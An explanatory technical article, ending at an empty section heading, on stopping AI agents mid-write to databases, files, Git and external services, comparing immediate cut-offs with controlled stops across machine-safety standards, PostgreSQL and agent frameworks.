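# Stopping an AI agent that is writing to shared state: immediate cut-off or controlled stop

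## What are the two ways to stop an agent that is writing?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model generates a request for an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which generates the next request. Companies use agents to edit code repositories, clean up databases and handle support tickets. Engineers call this data shared state because other people and programs also read and change it.

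Sometimes a person or a monitoring program has to stop an agent while it is changing shared data. The agent may be deleting the wrong records, or the person may have changed their mind. An immediate cut-off ends the agent's execution, or takes away its access, without waiting for work under way to finish. In a controlled stop, the software around the agent refuses new work, finishes or undoes the work under way, records the current state and then ends the agent. Both methods are much older than language models, and engineers who build industrial machines and operating systems have long experience of the drawbacks of each.

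### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, and a program called the harness turns that text into actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues harness design decisions, drawing on building one desktop harness and trying out ten others. It describes a loop in which the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions requested in it, and sends back the results, until no work remains. Each requested action is a tool call, with an identifier that lets the harness match the result to it. One task can take many rounds, and Joshi's own harness allows about 100 before it ends the run.

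The harness sends the model its context with every request. The context is the text the model works from: its instructions, earlier actions and their results.

The model never touches a database itself. Its reply is, in Joshi's words, "a request, not a decision", because the harness can still decline it under its permission rules. When stopping an agent, the harness therefore doesn't need the model's cooperation to drop a tool call that it has not yet started.

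### The path of a write

Suppose a company asks an agent to merge two duplicate customer accounts. The agent has to move the orders from the old account to the new one, delete the old account, change a customer number in a configuration file in the shared repository, and close the ticket for the merge.

The deletion, for example, begins as a few words in the model's reply. The harness reads them, checks them against its rules and starts a tool, often as a separate process on the same machine. The tool sends a request over the network to the database, which carries it out. A confirmation then travels back the same way, and the harness adds it to the context as the result.

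How much anyone can still do about the deletion depends on how far along this path it is. Joshi reports that harnesses commonly start read-only calls before the model has finished its reply but hold writes until the reply is complete. In such a harness, a stop that arrives while the model is still producing text comes before any write in that reply has started, though writes from earlier replies may still be running. Once the tool has sent its request, killing the harness does not cancel the request. The deletion is now an in-flight write, meaning that it has started but nobody has confirmed its outcome. An agent can have several in-flight writes at once, since tool calls may run in parallel and finish in a different order than they started.

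Once a write passes its commit point, it is visible or durable, and its sender can no longer simply withdraw it. For the deletion, this point is when the database records the change as final. For the configuration file, it is when the agent pushes the change to the shared repository. Despite its name, the command "git commit" comes before this point, because it records the change only in the agent's own copy, where no one else reads it. The harness receives confirmation slightly after the commit point. If the connection breaks in that gap, the deletion has happened but the harness cannot determine this, which engineers call an unknown outcome.

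Databases offer some protection through transactions. A transaction is a group of writes that the database applies either completely or not at all, a property called atomicity. If the agent moves the orders and deletes the old account in one transaction, other users see both changes or neither. If the agent stops after moving the orders but before committing the transaction, the database discards the move and the old account still has its orders. This protection normally covers only the one database, so it does not extend to the configuration file or the ticket.

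An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting the ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent. Adding 50 euros of credit to the customer's account is not, because doing it twice adds 100. When it is unclear whether an operation took effect, retrying it is safe only if it is idempotent.

### Stop categories in machinery

The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives the three categories:

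- Category 0 removes power at once, and the machine comes to rest however it can.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest under control and leaves power on.

An emergency stop generally has to be category 0 or 1, and a risk assessment determines which. According to *Physical AI*, the 2016 edition of the standard makes an exception, allowing power to stay on if this prevents an additional hazard and a monitor checks that the machine remains at rest. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, a trade-press guide, states the rule without the exception and gives the normal production stop as an example of category 2. It adds that an emergency stop must override every other function and that the machine may restart only after a manual reset.

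EU law requires an emergency stop to halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", as the European Commission explains in its 2024 guide to the Machinery Directive. For some machines, an immediate power cut is enough. Others need power to brake, and a few need it even after they have stopped, because a raised part would otherwise fall. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), in a comparison of robots, describes a further variant of category 1 for robot arms, in which the controller has to keep the arm on its planned path while it slows down.

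Cutting power to a walking robot can do harm. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied a work cell in which a two-legged robot picks up and puts down small cubes. Classical machine safety assumes that a machine without power is harmless, a property they call fail-passive. A biped is not fail-passive, because it falls over if it loses power in mid-step. Their system therefore commands the robot to halt and stand in balance, with its motors still powered.

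The drawback is that the safe stop now depends on the robot's own balancing software, which runs on a computer with no safety rating. Ding and colleagues argue that established methods can assign a failure rate to everything up to the point where the stop command leaves the safety controller, but not to what the robot then does. The methods do work for the conventional emergency stop they use as a comparison, which ends in two electrical switches that cut the power. Theirs is a feasibility study of one cell, but the problem does not depend on the details of that cell. A controlled stop, unlike a cut-off, needs the thing being stopped, or something close to it, to keep working properly for a few more moments, and people often use the stop because that thing has not been working properly.

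Category 2 also has an equivalent for agents, a paused agent that keeps its passwords and access tokens. The European Commission requires monitoring for a machine that stops with its power on, because a fault in the control system could set it moving again. A fault could likewise set the paused agent running again.

The comparison with machines fails when an agent's write has already reached another company's server. Someone can cut the power to a machine's motors, but no switch on the agent's side can stop that write.

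### SIGTERM and SIGKILL

Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux and macOS, has a version of both stops. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can send a running process short notices called signals, and two of these can end it.

SIGTERM signals a process to end. A programmer can write a handler for it, which is code that runs when the signal arrives and might finish the current request, save a file and close the database connection. The programmer can also have the program ignore the signal. A program can't handle or ignore SIGKILL. The kernel ends the process without running any more of the program's code.

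SIGTERM only gives a program the chance to make a controlled stop. If the programmer wrote no handler for it, SIGTERM ends the process about as abruptly as SIGKILL does. Administrators therefore tend to send SIGTERM, wait for a fixed time (the grace period), and then send SIGKILL to whatever is still running. Robotics has a similar practice, which *Physical AI* calls a fallback ladder. The system has a ranked set of responses, from controlled slowing to removing power, and picks one that does not rely on a failed part.

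Unix can also pause a process, with a signal called SIGSTOP, but SIGSTOP is a poor match for category 2. It freezes the process wherever it is, possibly in the middle of a transaction, which is more like freezing the robot in mid-step.

These signals act on processes on one machine. Sending SIGKILL to a harness does not by itself end a tool that the harness started as a separate process, and it has no effect on a request that the database has already received.

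### How an agent differs from an ordinary program

If the company had merged its accounts with an ordinary script, the programmer would have written the steps in order. She could then read the code, find the places where a stop does no harm (called safe points), and write a SIGTERM handler that lets the script run to the next safe point before it stops.

The model chooses each of the agent's steps after seeing the result of the last, so nobody has written them down in advance, and the same task may go differently on another day. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for undoing agents' actions, adds that an agent writes and runs its commands without human review, so it can break a live system before its user notices. The harness's programmer can write a SIGTERM handler that waits for the current tool call to return. But that handler contains nothing about customer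 accounts, so it can't determine that the orders have moved and the old account should now be removed. To finish the task, the harness would have to prompt the model for the remaining steps and carry them out, which means letting the agent continue.

The agent also writes to systems with different owners. Guo and colleagues separate local state, meaning the files and processes in the agent's own sandbox (a closed-off environment on the machine where it runs), from remote state, which belongs to whoever provides the service. The operator can copy the sandbox and restore it later. The agent can see and change remote state only through the provider's interface, which may offer neither a snapshot nor an undo. In their example, an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its corrections. If someone restores only the local files, the report no longer matches the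 database. The account merge has the same problem with a database, a repository and a ticket system, which may each belong to a different team or company. When an ordinary program writes to several systems, its programmers can at least see in advance which systems these will be.

A well-made script that moves 400 orders records its progress in a file or a table, so that a later run can continue from order 251 if the first stops after 250. An agent's only record of its progress may be its context. Some harnesses save the conversation as they go, and Joshi treats an append-only log as the source from which the harness can rebuild everything else. But harnesses also shorten long conversations by replacing the older part with a summary, which could easily omit a detail such as "250 of 400 moved".

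Even a complete log shows only what the harness has sent and received. If a cut-off falls between a commit point and its confirmation, the log ends with a request that has no result, though the database may already contain the change. Restoring the conversation to an earlier point does not undo the database update, as Guo and colleagues note.

An immediate cut-off risks partial writes, where only part of a change takes effect. A controlled stop can avoid them, but only by letting the agent keep writing after someone has decided to stop it.

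## What is left behind when an agent is cut off mid-write?

What a cut-off leaves behind depends mainly on the store the agent was writing to. A database automatically discards an unfinished transaction. A plain file keeps whatever the agent had already written, and another company's server may still complete a request after the agent that sent it has ended.

Suppose a software company hosts the customer records of a shop. The shop has bought an upgrade, so the company has an agent move the shop's 1,000 customer records from an old database table to a new one. The agent works through four steps:

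1. It copies the records into the new table in ten transactions of 100 records each.
2. It changes a setting in the company's shared repository that determines which of the two tables the company's programs use.
3. It deletes the old rows in one transaction.
4. It calls a billing service, which belongs to another company, to charge the shop 500 euros for the upgrade.

### One database transaction

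Say someone kills the agent and its tools during the seventh batch, after the agent has inserted 60 of the 100 records but before it commits them. The connection to the database breaks. In the PostgreSQL database, a separate server process handles each connection. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, this process rolls back any open transaction before it exits. The 60 records disappear, and no other user saw them.

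This works only if the agent opened a transaction. If its tool sends the inserts one at a time without opening one, PostgreSQL treats each insert as its own transaction, and the cut-off leaves 60 records in the table. The connection also has to break, and it can stay open if the harness has stopped but the tool is still running.

The database server can itself fail mid-transaction, for example in a power cut. PostgreSQL guards against this with a write-ahead log, which is "basically a change-log for the database" (Momjian, 2026, *The Wonderful World of WAL*). The central rule is that the server may write a change to its data files only after the log records describing it have reached permanent storage (Postgres Pro, *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*).

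For batch seven, the server adds a log record for each row it inserts, and each record includes the transaction number. When the agent commits, the server adds a commit record, forces the log to disk and only then sends the confirmation. It can write the rows themselves to the data files before or after that.

After a crash, the server reads through the log and redoes any change that is missing from the data files. This may bring back the 60 rows of the unfinished batch. But the log contains no commit record for their transaction, so the server treats it as aborted and hides its rows from every reader until a later clean-up removes them. If the commit record did reach the disk, the server keeps all 100 rows.

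The crash may also have interrupted a write to the log or to a data file. PostgreSQL's *Reliability and the Write-Ahead Log* describes a protection for each case. Every log record has a checksum, so the server can detect a damaged record. The log also holds copies of whole data pages, which the server can use to restore a page that was only partly written to disk.

PostgreSQL's developers rely on this log even for shutting the database down. PostgreSQL's *Shutting Down the Server* lists three modes:

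- In a smart shutdown, the server refuses new connections but lets existing sessions finish their work. It shuts down when the last session has ended.
- In a fast shutdown, the server refuses new connections and makes its processes abort their current transactions and exit. Then it shuts down in the normal way.
- In an immediate shutdown, the server tells its processes to quit, sends SIGKILL to any that are still running after five seconds, and skips the normal shutdown work. It has to replay the log at the next start.

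A smart shutdown during batch seven would let the agent finish that batch, and the remaining three as well if it kept its connection open. A fast or immediate shutdown would discard batch seven and keep the first six, leaving 600 records in the new table. After an immediate shutdown the database must also run recovery at the next start, and the documentation recommends this mode only in emergencies, but no committed data is lost.

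PostgreSQL's smart shutdown mode waits for every client to disconnect, so it has the weakness of any stop that waits for others to finish. It was the shutdown command's default for a long time, until the developers changed the default to fast in 2015. In his report of the change, Paquier (2015), a PostgreSQL developer, called smart "the polite one" because it waits.

Sending SIGKILL to PostgreSQL's supervisor process is worse than any of these three ways of stopping it. The supervisor cannot pass the signal on to its subprocesses, so an administrator may have to kill them one by one.

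### Ten transactions in a row

The database saves each batch in full or not at all, but it has no record that the ten batches belong together. After the cut-off in batch seven, the new table contains 600 complete and correct records, and nothing in the table marks it as unfinished.

The company's programs still use the old table, because the agent has not yet changed the setting. That table has all 1,000 customers, so the programs run as before. A colleague who queries the new table for a sales report gets only 600 customers, with no warning that the rest are missing.

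The old table also keeps changing. If a customer from the first batch moves house an hour after the copy, her new address goes into the old table only, and the copy is wrong. A careful agent would compare the two tables before changing the setting, but an agent that has been cut off never gets to that check, and the 600 copies become less accurate over time.

This outcome is fairly mild because of the order of the steps. If the agent had deleted each batch from the old table in the same transaction that copied it, the company's programs would have found only 400 of the shop's customers after the cut-off, even though each transaction was correct on its own.

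If the cut-off comes a moment later, when the tool has already sent the commit for batch seven, the new table holds either 600 or 700 records. The harness has no confirmation, so its log doesn't show which. Someone can find out by counting the rows once the agent's database session has ended.

A new agent taking over the work may need more than a count. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, sort the state that agents use by who can observe it, undo it and reproduce it. Only the agent can observe its own context, and nobody can reproduce it exactly. In their example, a coding agent crashes after thinking through several possible edits but before writing any. The repository is unharmed, but the replacement agent must either redo the reasoning or infer its predecessor's progress from whatever it left behind.

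In the migration, the first agent may have set aside a dozen records with faulty addresses for the end. If that decision was only in its context, the replacement sees 600 rows, continues from what looks like number 601, and misses the dozen. Mraz and colleagues argue this point from their example. Their experiments measured conflicts between agents working in parallel, not how often a replacement goes wrong in this way.

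### Files

Most file systems don't offer anything like a database transaction. The simplest way to update a file is to empty it on opening and then write the new content. If the agent's tool stops between those two steps, the file is left empty. If it stops halfway through writing a long file, only the first half is there. Any program that reads the file before it is repaired gets the same incomplete content.

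Programmers have a standard remedy, which the University of Washington's *Lecture* on crash consistency sets beside the simple method:

1. Write the new content to a temporary file.
2. Force that file to disk with a command called fsync.
3. Rename the temporary file to the name of the real one.

The rename replaces the old file in a single action, so readers see either all of the old content or all of the new. A cut-off before the rename leaves the old file intact, with a stray temporary file next to it. The fsync matters in a power cut because, without it, the new name could reach the disk before the content.

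Even experienced programmers get this kind of protection wrong. Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues (2014), in *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal*, examined eleven widely used systems, including the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL and the version control systems Git and Mercurial. Their tool, ALICE, records every file system request a program makes during a typical task. It then works out which combinations of those changes could be on the disk after a crash, recreates each combination as real files, and tests whether the program still works with them.

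The study found 60 places in the source code that rely on behaviour the file system may not provide. Of these, 25 could leave a program unable to open its data, 12 could lose data, and 5 could produce wrong results without any error message. A common cause was that programmers assumed writes would reach the disk in the order they were made, but file systems often rearrange writes to save time.

These numbers come from ALICE's default model of a file system, which has very few guarantees, fewer than the file systems most people used. When Pillai and colleagues modelled actual Linux file systems, the count ranged from 10 flaws on the safest configuration to 31 on the riskiest. The programs and file systems date from 2014, and developers have changed both since. In slides, Pillai (2017) mentions another 2014 study, of eight databases, and notes that every application in the two studies had some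 form of error.

Most of these flaws appear only when the whole machine crashes, which matters more for stopping agents. When someone kills only a process, the operating system keeps running and still holds everything the process had handed over. The remaining risk is that the program made only some of a set of changes that needed to take effect together. Six of the flaws, in four of the programs, were of this kind. In three of those programs the consequences seemed minor, such as an unreliable history log in Git. Pillai and colleagues suggest that such flaws do less damage because they are easy to reproduce in testing.

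Killing a harness and its tools does less damage to files than a power cut. Switching off the agent's entire virtual machine is much closer to a power cut, because the operating system inside it loses whatever it had not yet written to disk.

Writing to a temporary file also protects only one file at a time. If the agent is renaming a function that appears in five source files and someone cuts it off after three, each file is whole but the program no longer runs.

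### Git

Git adds commits, which group changes to several files. Pillai and colleagues traced how this works. Git stores content in object files, which it never modifies once they have their permanent names. Each branch has a small separate file that points to its latest commit. To update a branch, Git writes the new pointer to a file whose name ends in ".lock" and then renames it to the branch file's name.

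The lock file therefore serves as the temporary file for the update and, while it exists, prevents other Git processes from changing the same branch. Git uses the same method for its index, the list of what will go into the next commit. If the process is cut off before the rename, the branch and all earlier commits are untouched, but the lock file remains. The next Git command that needs that branch or index then fails with an error, even though no process is using the lock any more. Git normally removes its lock files when it receives SIGTERM, but it can't after SIGKILL.

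Pillai and colleagues counted deleting a leftover lock file as part of the ordinary recovery users should expect to do. They also found nine flaws in Git as it was in 2014. In one, a system crash at the wrong moment made every later commit to the repository fail.

A rebase takes longer than a commit and can be interrupted at more points. It reapplies one branch's commits, one by one, on top of another branch. If someone kills the agent after three of five commits, the branch still points to the original five, but the working copy is on the new series, which ends at the third commit. Git records the state of the rebase in the repository's hidden folder, so a person or another agent can continue or abandon it. A replacement agent that doesn't check for this may add its own commits to the half-finished series. All of this happens in the agent's own copy of the repository, so nobody else is affected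 yet.

Other people see the agent's changes once it pushes them. Suppose the company keeps the settings for its website and its reporting program on separate branches, and the agent pushes both at once. By default, the server updates each branch separately, so it may accept one and reject the other, or fail after updating the first. If only the website's branch is updated, the website will use the new table while the reporting program still uses the old one, and the reports will be empty once the agent deletes the old rows.

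With the "--atomic" option, the server updates either all the branches in the push or none, and if the server can't do this, the push fails. This works only within a single repository. An agent that is cut off before the server's answer arrives still leaves no record of whether the branches were updated.

### Java's Thread.stop

A leftover lock file is a nuisance, but clearing locks automatically can be worse. For almost three decades, the programming language Java had a command that did this.

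A Java program can run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side and share memory. A thread usually takes a lock before changing a shared object, so that no other thread sees the object half changed. Thread.stop ended another thread immediately and, as OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024) explains, released every lock that thread held. If the thread was halfway through a change, other threads could then read and use the damaged object. The user received no warning, and the effects might appear hours or days later.

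A database also releases locks when it aborts a transaction, but it undoes the transaction's changes first. Java had no record of its objects' earlier state, so it could not restore them.

In theory, a programmer could have caught the stop inside the thread and repaired the object. OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, gives two reasons why this was impractical. The stop could arrive at almost any instruction, so the programmer would have had to plan for a half-finished change at each one. A second stop could also arrive during the repair, and the programmer would have had to handle that interruption too.

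Java's developers advised against Thread.stop in 1998. According to OpenJDK's *Release Note*, they disabled it in version 20 and removed it in version 26, released in March 2026. They recommend instead that a thread regularly check a variable and end in an orderly way when the variable's value indicates that it should stop.

Leftover lock files are annoying, and a harness programmer could easily repeat the mistake by deleting them all whenever an agent stops. If the agent was halfway through a change that one of those locks protected, nothing then stops the next program from using the damaged data.

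### Several systems at once

Now suppose someone cuts off the migration agent after it has pushed the setting but before it deletes the old rows. All ten batches and the setting are committed. The agent has received confirmation of both, so every outcome is known. It has not started the deletion or the charge.

Programs that have loaded the new setting use the new table, while those that have not yet reloaded their settings still use the old one. Each table holds all 1,000 customers, so all the programs work for now, but they record changes in different places, and a report that reads both tables counts 2,000 customers.

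The state itself is less dangerous than what a replacement agent may do next. The database contains two full tables but no record of which one is in use, because that information is in the repository. An agent that looks only at the database may restart the copy, which would overwrite the new table with old rows and erase every change customers have made since the switch.

No single transaction covers the database, the repository and the billing service, so nothing rolls back the earlier steps when a later one doesn't happen. Two-phase commit is a method for committing to several stores together. In the first phase, a program acting as coordinator has each store do its part of the work and save it so that the store can either commit or roll back later, whatever happens in between. Once all the stores have reported that they are ready, the coordinator sends each one the command to commit.

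The protocol is vulnerable between the phases. A store that has reported ready can't decide alone whether to commit or roll back, because another store may have refused and rolled back, or may already have received the command and committed. Until the decision arrives, the store is in doubt and has to keep its part of the work and the locks that go with it.

If the harness is the coordinator, killing it at that moment leaves every store in doubt. Suppose the old and new tables are in two different PostgreSQL databases and the agent moves each batch between them with two-phase commit. Someone cuts it off after both databases have reported ready for batch seven. An ordinary transaction would roll back when the connection broke, but these two transactions stay pending even if an administrator restarts the databases. The old database still shows the 100 records, but a program that tries to change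 one has to wait, possibly for days.

PostgreSQL's documentation cautions against leaving transactions in this state for long. They hold their locks and interfere with the clean-up that reclaims disk space, and in extreme cases the database could shut itself down. PostgreSQL lists them in a separate table, so an administrator who knows to look there can commit or cancel each one by hand.

Most agents can make only limited use of the method anyway, because every store has to support it. Git has no such first phase to share with a database, and a typical billing service doesn't let customers prepare a charge and confirm it later as part of someone else's transaction.

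### The unknown outcome

In the last case, someone cuts the agent off after it has sent the request to charge the shop 500 euros but before the reply arrives. All 1,000 records are in the new table, the setting points to it, and the old rows are gone. The company's programs work normally, but nobody at the company can tell whether the shop has paid.

The request may never have reached the billing service, or the service may have rejected it. The service may have made the charge and sent a confirmation that no program received. Or it might still be working on the request, and the charge will then appear after the agent has stopped. The harness's log looks the same in all of these cases. The shop may see a charge on its account that is missing from the company's books.

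*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for an agent that creates an invoice, updates a business record and notifies a customer. If the first call times out, the agent cannot tell from the timeout whether the invoice exists. An update to many records may change some of them before returning an error. The paper points out that the difference between a failed call and one with an unknown outcome is fundamental to any system in which one computer calls another.

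An agent whose call has timed out is still running and can check whether the write went through, but after a cut-off, a person or another program first has to notice that the outcome is uncertain.

If the first request succeeded and someone sends it again, the shop is charged twice and pays 1,000 euros in total. If nobody resends it, the company may never receive its money. A retry can be safe if the service recognises repeated requests by an idempotency key, an identifier sent with each request. However, the agent must have sent the key with the first request, and Zhu and colleagues note that a key can expire.

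The commit for batch seven could have an unknown outcome too, but the company owns the table and can count the rows to find out. If the table allows each customer number only once, the database will also refuse a second copy of the batch. Without that rule, a retry could leave 100 customers in the table twice.

The company can ask the billing service for a list of charges. If the upgrade is on it, the charge went through. Zhu and colleagues warn that a missing charge doesn't prove a retry is safe. The list may lag behind the actual charges, or the first request may still be on its way.

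## How does a controlled stop work?

A controlled stop gives the harness time to collect replies to requests the agent has already sent, as long as the harness starts nothing new. If the company had let its migration agent wait for the billing service's reply, the company would know whether the shop had paid.

### The steps in order

NVIDIA's *Graceful Shutdown*, a guide to its Dynamo software for running language models on servers, describes the basic procedure. The program refuses new requests, lets current ones finish, and then cleans up. An agent that writes to shared state needs a few more steps, because someone has to know afterwards what happened to each write. In the pseudocode below, the supervisor is the program that started the harness and can kill it.

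```
supervisor:
    tell the harness to stop, and start a timer
    wait until the harness exits or the grace period ends
    if the harness is still running:
        kill the harness and its tools
        report every unconfirmed write as uncertain

harness, when told to stop:
    1. refuse new tasks and new tool calls
    2. wait for a safe point, keeping a few seconds in reserve
    3. for each write that was in flight:
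           confirmed               -> done
           transaction still open  -> roll back -> undone
           anything else           -> uncertain
    4. save progress
    5. release locks
    6. report what is done, undone and uncertain, then exit
```

Refusing new work comes first because otherwise the agent could keep starting tool calls and the wait in step 2 might never end.

Step 3 sorts the writes by what the harness can still do about them. For example, a write to another company's server goes into the report as uncertain if the server has not replied in time.

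The harness saves its progress before it releases any locks, because another program may take a lock as soon as it is free and will need an accurate record of how far the work got. If a lock protects a half-made change, the harness should leave the lock in place and list it in the report. Releasing it would expose the unfinished change to other programs, just as Java's Thread.stop could expose unfinished changes to other threads.

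For the migration agent, stopped during batch seven, the report might list six batches as done, the seventh as undone and nothing as uncertain.

The timer belongs in the supervisor because the harness may be the part that has failed. A harness that hangs in step 2 may never check its own deadline.

### Safe points

The harness could use any of several places in the agent's work as a safe point, and they provide very different guarantees. The earliest is in the middle of a reply. A model generates its reply in small pieces of text called tokens, which the harness receives as a stream.

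| Where the agent stops | What has finished | What may be unfinished | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between streamed tokens | Nothing in the current reply | Writes from earlier replies, and the rest of the task | A fraction of a second |
| Before the next tool call | The call that was running | Other calls in the same reply, and all later steps | One tool call |
| After the current turn | The model's reply and every call in it | Later steps of the same change | One reply and all its calls |
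| At a transaction boundary | One transaction in one database | Other transactions and other systems | One transaction |
| At the end of the task | Every step the agent took | Nothing, if the agent did the task correctly | No fixed limit |

Stopping between tokens is quick, but the harness must throw away any tool call that the model had not finished writing. A file path that breaks off early could name a whole folder instead of one file, so Anthropic tells programmers who build on its coding agent, Claude Code, to treat a tool call as incomplete if the reply ends while the call is still open. Programmers also have to check what a given command stops. In Pydantic's agent framework, cancelling a stream ends the current reply but not the run, which takes a different command to end.

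Stopping an agent after its current turn can leave shared records wrong. A turn here is one reply from the model together with the tool calls it requests. Suppose an agent has to move 20 chairs from one warehouse's stock list to another's. In one turn it subtracts 20 from the first list, and after seeing that this worked, it adds 20 to the second list in the next turn. If the agent is stopped after the first turn, its tool call has finished, but 20 chairs are missing from the company's records.

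If the model had put both calls in one reply, the same stop would have left the lists correct. A turn ends where the model's reply ends, whatever state the data is in, and that point can differ between runs.

A finished tool call doesn't guarantee a finished write. If the agent's database connection stays open between calls, the agent can open a transaction in one turn and commit it three turns later. If the agent is stopped in between, the transaction stays open and holds its locks until the connection closes. A tool can also start a long job in the background and return at once, so the turn ends while the job is still writing.

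Promises of consistency in agent software often apply to the conversation. AgentScope's *Interrupt Agent*, for example, states that an interrupted agent's context is left "in a consistent state" so that the user can continue with a new message. This is useful because a model provider may reject a conversation containing a tool call without a result, but it does not make the shared state consistent.

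In June 2026 Agno, which makes another agent framework, still told users that a cancelled run would stop after its current step "without leaving resources in an inconsistent state". By July, Agno's *Cancelling a Run* warned instead that an operation in progress may finish and that cancelling "does not roll back external side effects". The newer wording is the accurate one for any framework that stops between steps, because the framework has no information about which steps belong together.

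Of these places to stop, only a transaction boundary comes with a consistency guarantee from the database, and that guarantee covers only the database's own data and the rules its designers set. If the agent subtracts the chairs in one transaction and adds them in another, stopping between the two is no safer than stopping at the end of the turn.

### Stop commands in current agent software

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has two ways to stop a run that is streaming its output. According to OpenAI's *ストリーミング*, the Japanese edition of its streaming guide, cancel() stops the run at once by default, while cancel(mode="after_turn") lets the current turn finish. In the second case, the SDK lets the model complete its reply, executes pending tool calls, saves the session, and stops before the next turn, according to *Results*, an unofficial copy of the SDK's reference pages.

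In "after_turn" mode, the SDK executes pending tool calls, which departs from step 1 of the procedure. Suppose the model is halfway through a reply that requests the deletion of three customer accounts when an operator stops the run. The SDK lets the model finish the request and then deletes all three accounts. The mode suits a user who has seen enough output but is a poor choice for an operator who wants to prevent the next write.

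The default mode has the opposite problem, and it may not stop every tool immediately. Since version 0.8.0, the SDK has run tools written as synchronous Python functions on separate threads, according to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*. Python has no command for ending a thread from outside, so such a tool can keep writing after the SDK has cancelled the run.

Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from Amazon Web Services, stops an agent before its next tool call, but tools that are already running are "never forcibly interrupted" (Strands Agents, 2026). A tool can check for the stop signal and end early; otherwise it runs to completion. The TypeScript edition gained this feature in version 1.0.0-rc.3, a pre-release of 8 April 2026.

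The Python and TypeScript editions of Strands differ in how soon they detect a stop. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop* lists two checks for the Python edition, one during the model's reply and one before tools run. The TypeScript edition also checks at the top of each loop and between sequential tool calls. If a reply requests five sequential deletions and the stop arrives during the second, the TypeScript edition skips the last three. The Python edition has no listed check between tool calls, so all five may go through.

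After a stop signal, how much data a running tool can still change depends on how it was programmed. Google's *Cancel agent runs*, which covers version 1.0.0 of the company's TypeScript agent kit, includes a sample tool that processes a list of items. The tool checks for the stop signal before each item and, if the signal is present, returns the number of items processed so far. A tool written this way can stop safely after any item, provided that the changes to each item are valid without the rest, and the count it returns supplies the "done" part of the report.

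Eino, a framework from the open-source project CloudWeGo, lets the caller choose the safe point. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes three modes, which arrived in the pre-release version 0.9.0-alpha.9:

- CancelImmediate interrupts the agent without waiting.
- CancelAfterChatModel waits for the model's current reply to finish.
- CancelAfterToolCalls waits for all current tool calls to finish.

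CancelAfterChatModel is a good choice for an agent that is about to write, because it stops the agent after the model has requested the write but before the tool starts it. CancelAfterToolCalls is better for an agent that is already writing. A caller can also combine the two, in which case the agent stops at whichever point it reaches first.

Eino also has a command that stops the loop around the agent. By default, it waits for the current "turn" to finish, which in Eino means the agent's whole response to a batch of user messages and can include many replies and tool calls. OpenAI's *Running agents* also uses "turn" in this broader sense, but "after_turn" in the company's Python toolkit refers to a single reply and its tool calls. An operator who reads "stops after the current turn" therefore can't tell from that phrase whether the agent will write once more or fifty times.

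### Waiting, saving and reporting

An agent may never reach a safe point. CloudWeGo notes that an Eino agent can get stuck in a long tool call or model call, so it advises programmers always to set a time limit with the two waiting modes. When the limit expires, Eino cancels the agent immediately. The caller learns whether the agent stopped at a safe point, ran out of time, or had already finished. The cancel command in Strands has no such escalation. If a tool hangs and never checks the cancel signal, the stop hangs too, just as a PostgreSQL smart shutdown hangs when a client never disconnects.

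A time limit does not help when the write in progress is the problem. If an agent is deleting the wrong 50,000 rows in one transaction, a stop that waits for the tool call to return will let the database commit the deletion, whereas a rollback would save the rows. The stop request should therefore specify whether the harness should finish open transactions or roll them back. The stop commands in the OpenAI toolkit, Strands and Eino do not offer that choice, so the programmer has to build it into the database tool.

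The toolkits also differ in what they save. Eino can store a checkpoint when it stops and continue from it later. It also reports whether the save failed, and the caller can attach a reason for the stop. In OpenAI's TypeScript toolkit, a program can resume an unfinished turn from its saved state, as OpenAI's *Streaming* explains. A cancelled Strands run can't resume.

LangChain's hosting service runs agents for other companies, and its *How to cancel a run* describes two kinds of cancellation. The default, "interrupt", keeps the run's history and its state after the last completed step. If the run was stopped in the middle of a step, resuming from that saved state may repeat a write that has already gone through.

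The other kind, "rollback", is for users who want to "fully discard a run and its effects", where the effects are only the service's own records. It deletes the run's history and returns the conversation to its earlier state, but it does not restore a customer table that the agent has changed. An operator who expects it to work like a database rollback could lose both the original data and the history needed to find the agent's changes.

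Several of these commands return before the stop is complete. LangChain's cancel request returns by default as soon as the service accepts it, when the run's status may still be "running". The programmer has to add a wait option to learn when the run has ended. For its toolkits, OpenAI likewise advises that a program wait for the stream to finish before treating the run as settled. An interface that displays "stopped" as soon as the command returns is showing step 6 as complete when only step 1 is known to be.

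### Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, has a controlled stop with a firm deadline. It runs programs in pods, which are groups of one or more containers. When someone deletes a pod, Kubernetes marks it as terminating and sends SIGTERM to the main process in each container. The grace period is 30 seconds by default (Raveendran, 2024), after which Kubernetes sends SIGKILL to any process still running. An administrator can change the grace period in the pod's settings or in the delete command.

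A programmer can also define a preStop hook, a command that Kubernetes runs just before SIGTERM. For an agent, the hook could tell the harness to refuse new tool calls. According to *Graceful shutdown of pods with Kubernetes*, the countdown starts before the hook runs, so the hook uses part of the same 30 seconds. If the hook takes 10 seconds, the agent has 20 seconds left after SIGTERM. Katz (2024) notes in conference slides that the entire process has to be complete before SIGKILL arrives.

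Eino's escalation runs inside the program that runs the agent, while Kubernetes enforces its deadline from outside, so the deadline still applies if the harness has hung. A company that runs an Eino agent in Kubernetes has both timers and should set Eino's to expire first. If Eino waits 40 seconds for a safe point and Kubernetes waits 30, the agent never reaches steps 3 to 6.

If the agent is still writing when SIGKILL arrives, the result is the same as an immediate cut-off, except that the agent has had 30 more seconds to write.

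### Setting the grace period from measured write times

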